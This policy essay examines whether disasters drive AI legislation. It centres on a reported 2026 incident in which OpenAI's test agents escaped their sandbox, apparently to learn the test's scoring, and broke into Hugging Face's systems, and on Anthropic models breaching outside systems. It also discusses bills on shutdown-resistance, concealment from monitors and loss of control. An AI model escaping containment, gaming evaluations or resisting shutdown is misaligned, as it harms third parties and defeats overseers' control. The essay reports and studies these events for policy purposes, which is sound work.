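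A disaster might have made it more embarrassing to block a treaty on autonomous weapons, but people may not recognise a disaster caused by one, because its strikes can look like any other drone strike. In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones able to attack without an operator had pursued fighters in Libya the year before, but it did not establish whether the drones had chosen their own targets. By August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, though campaigners said they had been used in some conflicts.

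A treaty doesn't always need a disaster. In 1995 members of the same convention agreed by consensus to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army was known to have used them in battle. The major powers were willing to give up those lasers, but several want to develop autonomous weapons. States dissatisfied with consensus can negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did before the 1997 treaty, which China, Russia and the United States never joined. After the November conference Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, urged countries to start work on a strong agreement the following Monday. If they write one outside the convention, the states developing the most advanced weapons may stay out too.

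### Which warning shots led to agreements

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics, surveyed past disasters to ask when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. It compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19, with shorter remarks on other events. Its author concludes that agreements are more likely under five conditions:

- An established institution can bring states together.
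- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- States' interests are aligned.
- A solution is ready.

By this account, Three Mile Island led to no treaty because the harm stayed inside the United States. Chernobyl met the conditions, and the IAEA made quick agreement possible because the Soviet Union was already a member. The survey credits the IAEA's expertise and its ability to draft treaties, but doesn't mention the 1984 and 1985 guidelines, which support its point about ready solutions better than anything it cites.

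The survey also says that the five conditions must be in place before the crisis, but nobody can arrange in advance for a disaster to cross a border or have a clear cause. It dates the Soviet Union's full account of Chernobyl to 25 August, "three months later", but that was four months after the explosion and ten days after the experts had finished drafting both conventions. The experts needed to know where the radiation came from, but not why the reactor had exploded.

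The ozone case fits the condition about clear causes less well than the survey implies. States signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two weeks before scientists announced the results of the expedition that tied the Antarctic hole to chlorine from industrial chemicals. Members created the treaty's fund for developing countries in 1990, although the survey lists it among the original tools.

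COVID-19 shows that an existing institution and an enormous shock aren't enough to produce a quick agreement. Members of the World Health Organization took more than three years to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025 without the United States. They left the rules on sharing samples of dangerous microbes to an annex, which they had to settle before the agreement could open for signature.

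The survey describes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as arguably another warning shot, because it showed the public what AI could do. It says the release opened a policy window, which led to open letters from researchers, changes to the draft EU AI Act and new national AI safety institutes. The only agreements it led to between governments were non-binding declarations, such as the one from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

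This seems a fair description of the attention, but ChatGPT is a poor example of a disaster because OpenAI chose the release date and the release did no sudden harm. ChatGPT was also not the only cause of the attention. The best-known open letter, of March 2023, appeared eight days after the more powerful GPT-4 and named that model. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so this is another case where the attention came when a text was already under discussion.

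One binding treaty on AI exists, though the survey doesn't mention it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024. Preparatory work began in 2019, before ChatGPT's release, so the treaty isn't evidence that ChatGPT led to one. It also shows supporters of other proposed AI treaties that governments sometimes reach agreement without a disaster.

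### What a few cases can show

The survey describes its five conditions as a rough map and notes that they overlap. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives 32 possible combinations, and the four main cases can illustrate at most four of them. The survey also covers well-documented cases that people in AI governance often mention, so it probably leaves out many warnings that led to nothing.

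The nuclear cases have a similar problem. The 1986 conventions had prepared texts and required little of states, while the safety rules had no agreed text and could have cost a great deal. Either difference could explain why the conventions took five months and the safety rules eight years. The autonomous-weapons talks followed no disaster, but they also differ from both nuclear cases in subject and membership. They do show that a draft and broad support aren't enough for a treaty under a consensus rule.

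Comparing clauses within the Chernobyl talks avoids some of these difficulties, because the disaster, the states and the four weeks of drafting were the same for every clause. The experts readily adopted prepared wording on what facts to report and who directs foreign helpers. They left out prepared wording on joint planning, which would have required states to keep working together and become more involved in each other's emergency arrangements. They agreed on a clause about weapons accidents only on the last day, and it passed because it left every state free not to report such accidents.

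## AI incidents and the bills that followed, 2023 to 2026

The experts who met after Chernobyl took much of their wording from existing guidelines. American legislators did something similar after AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Two days after OpenAI admitted the break-in, members of the House introduced two bills, both based on drafts written before the admission. Congress had passed neither by early December.

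### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran agents, AI systems that take many steps without a person directing each one, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a model OpenAI had not released, and that they were looking for the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's scoring worked.

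OpenAI's technical report, also from August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes suddenness and rarity. The Hugging Face breach was certainly sudden, but it was rare only as far as the public knew. OpenAI called it "unprecedented", but on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. By 6 August Representative Ted Lieu was telling CNBC that AI models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

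The direct harm seems to have been modest, and the breach mattered mostly as a sign of worse to come, much as Three Mile Island did. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called it a "wake-up call" and expected such attacks to become common. The definition also requires a place or community that suffers the harm, and the breach meets this requirement only weakly. Hugging Face's users are mostly developers and researchers, and few voters would have seen themselves as possible victims the way airline passengers do after a crash.

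The public and officials learned of the breach at roughly the same time. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. OpenAI had known for about a day, a much shorter lead over the public than health officials had with COVID-19. From 16 to 21 July, however, people knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face but not whose it was. The first explanation came from OpenAI, the company responsible. Independent investigators published theirs five weeks later, after legislators had already chosen their bills.

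Birkland's two-year period for judging effects runs until July 2028 for this breach, so for now it is only a potential focusing event.

### Two bills on one day

On 23 July Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). It would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The same day Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers audits, incident reports and emergency orders for the most powerful models.

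Most accounts, including the law firm Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), treat the Kill Switch Act as a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), similarly says that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the breach and an earlier episode involving Anthropic.

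The announcement of the Hugging Face breach can't have prompted the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Every page of the posted text is stamped 13 July 2026, 1:07 p.m., three days before the announcement and a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026) noted part of this timing. The code at the foot of each page ends in 13, which looks like a version number, so drafting probably began some time earlier. In the bill's press release, one supporter praised the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question".

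The Anthropic episode is a likelier inspiration for the bill. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Access returned on 1 July. In an August op-ed, *AI already too powerful*, Lieu complained that the government had nothing between "do nothing" and "a shutdown felt around the world". His bill closely answers that complaint by asking officials to consider graduated responses, from slowing a system down to shutting it off. The dates fit this reading but don't prove it. If it is right, the drafters were thinking of a model already on sale, which would explain much of what the bill leaves out.

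The FRONTIER Act has a longer and better-documented history. Obernolte and Trahan had already released a much larger draft, the US House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), which is stamped 2 June. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that it included provisions from several earlier bipartisan bills, on subjects from whistleblowers to the energy use of data centres. The FRONTIER Act supplied legislative text for one part of the package, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill is stamped 22 July, the day after OpenAI's statement, so its drafters had a few hours at most to adjust it in response.

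AI regulation was already on the agenda in early June. Within a single week, the White House issued an executive order on AI security, OpenAI published a plan for a federal framework, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Moran had also introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* on 25 June (US House of Representatives, 2026).

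Both sets of sponsors had texts ready before they heard of the breach, so the difference between the bills isn't simply that one was written in a panic. The breach gave the sponsors an argument for their bills and perhaps a date for announcing them.

### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the breach?

The Act has two main parts. Within 90 days of its passage, DHS would have to write rules making each "covered entity" able to stop its system, cut off users or shut it down completely. DHS could also order any of these steps once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Act defines four such incidents:

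- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which the Act defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

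All four count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws.) OpenAI said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would not seem to trigger the emergency power.

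DHS could argue for the opposite reading, that the test stopped being a test when the agents got out. The Act defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real and outside OpenAI's control. The words "or other structured testing" weaken this argument, because the Act doesn't define structured testing. If red-teaming is the kind done in a controlled environment, the other kinds presumably include tests done outside one. A company could ask a federal appeals court to decide, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime unless the court suspended it.

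The definition of a covered entity is also ambiguous. A company must offer "such technology" to others and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If the phrase means one particular system, the unreleased model doesn't meet the definition. Neither does any model launched in 2026, however popular, because it earned nothing in 2025. If the phrase means all of a company's powerful systems together, OpenAI qualifies easily.

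DHS could fix part of this without Congress. The Act requires it to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" every year. Roll Call reported that the agency would also decide which incidents count, but the text does not give it the power to redefine "covered incident". Only Congress could change the exclusion for testing.

The drafters had a sensible reason to exclude tests. AI companies regularly try to provoke their models into hiding things or resisting shutdown, to see whether they will. Without an exclusion, companies would have to report each instance within 15 days, and some might test less. The exclusion keeps the Act from covering too much, but the Act may now miss the very case its sponsors cite. Excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment would have avoided both problems. Senator Copeland fixed a similar gap in his own bill within two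 months of the first reports of the Elixir deaths. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) still listed the Hugging Face question as open.

The duty to keep a shutdown mechanism would apply whether or not an incident had occurred, but DW pointed out that a kill switch in products on sale would not stop a model still in testing. More basically, somebody has to know when to use the switch. By OpenAI's dates, the attack had ended a week before the company connected it with its own agents. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC News that AI models could not yet take over computers on their own and resist being switched off, and he wanted Congress to require monitoring instead. The agents did get into somebody else's computers, which counts against the first half of his remark. But the breach supports his preference for monitoring because,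 judging by the dates, OpenAI's main problem seems to have been noticing the attack.

### What the FRONTIER Act would have covered

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" differently, as unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get round safeguards. Only deception has an exclusion for testing, which is limited to "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". The Act doesn't define loss of control, so a company could still dispute whether an incident qualifies, but agents that leave a sealed environment and attack a stranger's servers are a fairly clear example.

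| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest dated text | 13 July 2026 | 2 June 2026, as part of a larger draft |
| Systems | Training used computing power worth over $100 million | Training used over 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies that must report incidents | Those that sell access and earned $500 million from it the year before | Any developer of such a model |
| Unreleased models | Doubtful | Included, even for internal use |
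| Deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | DHS, after an incident | Commerce Department, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Top civil penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |
| State laws | Displaces only public-records laws | Bars new state duties on the same subjects |

The shorter deadline would have made no difference in July, because OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident a day after identifying its agents, sooner than either bill would have required. Deadlines matter more for a company that would prefer to keep quiet, and Anthropic's breaches dated back to April.

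The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would have been harder to use. It depends on a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face breach fell far short of that, although an official might have argued that the next breach would not. The Commerce Department could act before anyone was harmed. Under the Kill Switch Act, DHS could do so only if one of the other kinds of incident had already occurred. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), provisional orders would lapse after 45 days and final ones after 90 unless the department made a fresh finding, and these orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on such grounds. That last provision would rule out another improvised use of export law, and might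 leave the two departments disputing which was in charge if Congress passed both bills.

The older draft therefore fits the breach better on reporting, though perhaps for reasons other than its age. It is also longer, it covers development as well as sales, and its drafters could copy from laws that several states had already passed.

### Five months in Congress

The breach renewed interest in several proposals. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited it on 9 September when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wrote to Altman about a planned Senate investigation and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Senators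 John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working with Ted Cruz to revise an AI bill they had introduced in November 2023, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

By then, other events could also have prompted legislation. That September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower development. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that legislators could not rush AI legislation. The next day Trump dismissed talk of AI destroying the world as a "hoax".

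On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Anews reported that Paul thought an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and that he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers first, but Kennedy refused because it would cause delay.

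Kennedy had described his bill as applying to anyone who is "going to sell an advanced AI model". By that description, it might also not have covered the unreleased model, though Paul objected that it reached too far. A procedure that lets one senator stop a bill is an extreme case of friction, so the bill's failure is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for it.

That same day, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for acting before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". The House had only that week left before its recess.

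On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, in which the companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary and leaves room for later regulation, but Trump has described it as "self-policing", according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Such an agreement can weaken the case for a statute, much as BP's promises did in 2010, because opponents can ask for time to see whether it works.

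In the elections of 3 November the Democrats won both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so much of this concern may have been about electricity bills and land. The poll doesn't measure how many voters were thinking about agents that escape from tests.

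Lieu wanted his bill passed before the old Congress ended on 3 January 2027. "It can be done in a lame duck session," he said on 9 November, and nine days later House Democrats elected him to the fourth-highest post in their leadership. On 26 November his bill was still with the Homeland Security Committee. The FRONTIER Act had gathered 11 co-sponsors by mid-November but was losing its bipartisan support. According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting the act to displace only weaker state laws and might go ahead without Obernolte.

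In the lame-duck session, attention shifted to a different scandal. After reports that US officials suspected an associate of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of working for Chinese intelligence, members of both parties pushed to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported the idea. The proposed language came from bills that members had introduced earlier, including the Chip Security Act. If Congress does pass an AI measure before January, it will probably be about chips, and it will again draw on existing bills.

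As of 4 December 2026, none of these federal proposals is law: the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act, the AI Incident Reporting Act, the AI Emergency Button Act, the Stop Rogue AI Act and the superintelligence ban. The Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

The delay isn't unusual. It had been 136 days since OpenAI's statement, longer than Congress took to pass the USA PATRIOT Act or the thalidomide law, but much shorter than it took to legislate after the Elixir poisonings. Bills that don't pass by 3 January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

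The new Congress will be friendlier to regulation, but Democrats will still need four Republican votes in the Senate, where ending debate normally takes 60. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take the subject away from them.

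### What the states had already done

Similar rules were not rare before the breach, which suggests that it did not create the demand for them. California enacted SB 53, on safety plans and incident reports for the most powerful models, in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act that December. Illinois legislators had passed SB 315 by early June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the governor signed it before OpenAI's disclosure. In July, Trahan's office listed all three as examples of laws that the FRONTIER Act aimed to displace.

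The FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent auditors also has state predecessors. In early 2025, well over a year before the breach, California legislators introduced SB 813, which proposed state-recognised private bodies to certify AI safety, and AB 1405, which proposed a register of AI auditors.

These cases show that neither the ideas nor the statutes required a disaster. They don't rule out that the breach had an effect in Washington, where no such law had passed before. They also provide little evidence of how states respond to a breach, because the Illinois and New York legislatures finish most of their work by early June and will have their first full chance to respond in 2027.

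California's law may also not have covered the breach. Its list of critical safety incidents closely resembles the FRONTIER Act's, but it counts loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents hurt nobody. The FRONTIER Act omits that condition. Whether the change came before or after the news about Hugging Face, it makes the federal bill fit the incident much better.

The state laws may be doing more than the breach to bring about a federal law. AI companies would rather follow one federal rule than fifty state ones, and OpenAI's June plan proposed writing recent state laws into federal law. Nat Purser, who works on policy at an institute that favours compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that state legislation was increasing the pressure on Congress. Lieu has asked the industry whether it wants Congress to write the rules or leave them to every state.

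### Fake intimate images

Legislators have acted more readily on fake nude images made with AI. In October 2023 a student in Aledo, Texas, used AI to make fake nude pictures of girls at his school and shared them. Senator Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024 with the public support of one of the girls, and Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

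The European Union targeted the AI systems themselves. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised pictures of real people, including children. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, mainly to postpone and simplify parts of it, without a ban on such images. By the spring, both the European Parliament and the member governments had added one to their versions. The package took effect on 27 July, The National Law Review reported that month. Its ban on AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026.

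The order of events is good evidence that the Grok scandal put the ban into this particular law, but not that it gave anyone the idea. A 2024 directive on violence against women had already given EU countries until June 2027 to criminalize sharing manipulated intimate images without consent, and services that "undress" people in photographs had drawn complaints for years. The timing also helped supporters of the ban. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, so the Parliament and the governments had to finish the postponement before then, and supporters could attach the ban to a law that nobody wanted to delay.

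The harm was also easier to legislate against. Anyone on X could see the pictures and which chatbot had made them, so lawmakers didn't have to wait for a company to explain what had happened. The victims were identifiable, and almost nobody defended the practice or depended on it for income. A ban on such images still lets companies sell image generators, whereas a power to shut down a leading AI model could cut off every business that uses it, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

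## Whether prepared AI red-line texts would improve what is adopted

The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images passed quickly because people agreed about the harm and a law was already in progress. Campaigners also want bans on dangers that are harder to see, such as AI systems that copy themselves without permission or help someone build a biological weapon. They call these bans AI red lines, meaning that they prohibit a specified AI behaviour or use whatever its benefits. Existing red-line texts range from a list of examples to a law in force.

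### From appeals to binding bans

In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. Its more than 300 prominent signatories urge governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers offer ten examples but endorse no particular line, and they leave the wording to scientists and diplomats. On one of the examples, autonomous weapons, governments have since given themselves until 2028.

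Two of the examples are relevant to the breach at Hugging Face, but neither clearly covers it. One would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. OpenAI had not released its agents, which escaped from a test, and a platform for sharing AI models may not count as critical infrastructure. The other would prohibit systems that people cannot shut off immediately if they lose control of them. The ability to shut a system off would not help a company that hadn't noticed the attack, as OpenAI hadn't in July.

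*UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that AI is too powerful if it "escapes its testing environment" or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. The first criterion describes the July breach well. But a developer may not learn that a model can escape until it does, so a law would have to specify what the developer must do next, such as delete the model, repair the test environment or simply report the escape.

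Some researchers have written treaty language. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) uses the computing power needed to develop a system as a stand-in for how dangerous it is. Governments would ban systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" and require safeguards such as outside audits for those above a lower "Danger Threshold".

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a much fuller draft. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. Developers would need approval for runs above 10²², and governments would restrict research that makes training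 more efficient. Each article comes with a commentary and precedents from arms control. The researchers call their numbers guesses and accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

Under other proposals, governments would agree now to a halt that would begin later. In *Time*, the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty between at least the United States and China. The countries that joined would stop potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. According to the Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, government AI safety institutes would decide when the risks had become unacceptable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and makes recommendations for this treaty.

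The most fully drafted red lines are in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans, among other things, social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, and using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of these bans concern what people choose to do with AI, and they offer less guidance on conduct that nobody intended, which was the problem at Hugging Face.

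### What an adoptable text needs

A legislature can adopt a red line only if the text settles several practical questions.

| | Global appeal (2025) | Draft superintelligence treaty (2025) | EU AI Act, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited result | Ten examples, none endorsed | Superintelligence, and training above 10²⁴ operations | Listed uses |
| Who decides that someone has crossed the line | A future independent body | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | National regulators and courts |
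| Evidence | Auditable checks, with no details | Reports before training, inspections, whistleblowers | Regulators can demand documents |
| Testing | Not addressed | Permission for particular activities | Exempt before sale, except in real-world conditions |
| Updating | Not addressed | Emergency changes for 30 days, then approval | Yearly review, but changes need new legislation |
| Expiry | Not addressed | None, but it would end when conditions are safe | None |

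A red line is hard to write when nobody can safely test for the result it prohibits. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could check a model against that definition, so they add a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This gives inspectors something they can measure, but it makes the rule too broad. A hospital group that trained a harmless medical model above the limits would break the rule unless it had obtained an exception.

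Whether a rule ever takes effect can depend on who declares that its trigger has been met. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) published a sample trigger for a rule on exporting risky AI models. The rule would begin one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool could identify the models the rule covers, with error rates of at most 1 percent and a price of at most $10,000 per check. LawAI acknowledges that nothing in the text forces the Secretary to make that determination, so an administration opposed to regulation could put it off. A deadline for the decision would reduce the problem.

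The draft superintelligence treaty has a similar weakness. It requires a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours of an order, but the order needs the agreement of every member of the governing council, which at first means the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The treaty also lets both countries investigate with their own intelligence services, which would help detect cheating but would not give inspectors access to a site.

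A text's reporting requirements need to be checked against its other limits. The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Together they can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which training is banned, so secret training on that scale would be impractically slow. But they would take only about a week to pass 10²², the level at which a developer must report. For training runs between the two levels, inspectors would depend largely on developers' honesty and on informants.

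An exception for testing can be too wide, as in the AI Kill Switch Act. The EU's exemption is better worded, since it covers research and testing before a product goes on sale but not testing in real-world conditions. Under the draft treaty, officials could permit safety evaluations even above the training cap.

A text also needs a way to change as the technology does. The head of the treaty's technical body could alter a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues set no expiry date for the restrictions but suggest they might end after researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An open-ended law is easier to defend when the harm it is meant to prevent would be irreversible.

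### A sample clause and its test

A narrow red line, against AI agents that break into computers, shows how these parts fit together. The main American offences of computer intrusion apply to people who act on purpose, and OpenAI did not mean its agents to attack Hugging Face. The clause therefore has to cover break-ins that nobody ordered. A first attempt might read:

> No company may allow an AI agent to access a computer system without authorisation.

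This clause has no exclusion for testing, so it avoids the gap in the Kill Switch Act. But OpenAI could reply that it had not allowed anything, because it ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The clause should make whoever runs an agent responsible for where it goes. The word "company" is also too narrow, because LawAI's list of organisations that announced serious containment failures last summer includes the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

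Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations show why the word "access" may be too narrow. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems after appearing on PyPI, a public site where programmers get code. The model may never have logged in to any of them. Adding "or cause code to run on" a system would cover this case but would also ban ordinary browsing, because every request for a web page makes a server run code. The clause should instead refer to tricking someone into running code.

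Months passed between Anthropic's first breach and its disclosure. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach does little if the company isn't looking for breaches, so the text also needs to require companies to keep records and check them.

A government health portal, such as the one Australians use for Medicare, has both public pages and private accounts. If an agent reads the public pages although the site's terms forbid automated visitors, a prosecutor could call this unauthorised under the first wording, as prosecutors did with Lori Drew's MySpace profile. The law should not prohibit this. It should prohibit an agent from trying a thousand passwords on somebody's account, but the first wording would not cover this if every attempt failed, because the agent would not have gained access. Referring to technical barriers, and to attempts to get past them, fixes both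 problems. A patient should also be free to give an agent her own login to check a claim.

A bank may lawfully hire a firm to test its security by having an agent try to break into the bank's computers. The first wording permits this because the bank has authorised it, but a ban on getting past technical barriers would forbid it unless the clause makes an exception for the owner's permission. That exception also serves as a testing exclusion, because it lets a developer's agents attack machines the developer owns. It no longer applies once agents reach Hugging Face's servers, or a supplier's computers during the bank's test.

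Those cases shaped the wording, so invented ones are a harder test. Suppose an agent posing as a technician persuades a nurse to reveal her password. The agent might claim the exception because the account holder gave it the login, so the exception must require that she did so knowingly. Someone using a shopping assistant at home should not have to inspect its connection records every week, so that duty should fall only on developers and testers.

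With these changes and the remaining parts, the text might read:

1. Anyone who runs an AI agent must ensure that it does not get past a login or other technical barrier on a computer system, try to do so, or trick someone into running its code there.
2. Paragraph 1 does not apply if the system's owner has agreed in writing, including through published rules for security testers. Nor does it apply if account holders knowingly give an agent their own login for their own account.
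3. Developers of AI models, and anyone testing whether agents can break into systems, must record their agents' outside connections and check the records weekly.
4. Anyone who runs an agent and has reason to suspect a breach of paragraph 1 must report it to the agency within 72 hours.
5. The agency decides whether a breach has occurred and may order the agent stopped for 14 days. Only a court may extend the order.
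6. Fines are lower for people who took reasonable precautions and reported promptly.
7. The agency may change the periods in paragraphs 3 and 4 but not the rest.
8. Independent reviewers report in the third year on the breaches found and the harmless uses prevented. The law lapses after six years unless the legislature renews it.

Paragraph 6 was included because a strict duty gives people a reason to hide a breach. The text never defines "AI agent", which would normally be a serious fault, but the definition matters less when the law lets anyone read public pages. Paragraph 1 would rarely apply to a search engine's software.

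The clause still doesn't cover an agent that knocks a public website offline by flooding it with requests, since the agent could do this without passing any barrier. Covering that would require a rule on how much traffic is too much. The clause also puts no duty on the developer when a criminal runs its model, as in the operation Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, because the duty falls on whoever runs the agent. Legislators may want to hold developers responsible for that too, but that would be a different and much more disputed rule.

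### What drafting early can do

The most familiar argument for preparing red lines is that it would speed up adoption. Scher and colleagues write that once world leaders decide to act, it will be essential to have measures ready for negotiation and rapid adoption. That is plausible for a treaty with thresholds, inspections and rules about chips, which would take a long time to write from nothing. The guidelines written before Chernobyl probably sped up the two conventions that followed, but those conventions required little of governments, whereas the superintelligence treaty would require them to stop some of the most valuable research in the world. A ready text would save weeks of drafting but do little to shorten the dispute over stopping that research.

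The argument that preparation makes a text more precise is stronger, at least for a narrow rule. The sample clause's first wording failed on nearly every case, and most of the corrections changed only a few words. A drafter can make such corrections between disasters by asking a security tester and a hospital administrator how the wording would affect them.

A text written early can still have flaws, though. The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act wrote theirs early, and it had the exclusion for testing. Trying the wording on cases helps, but someone has to choose to do it.

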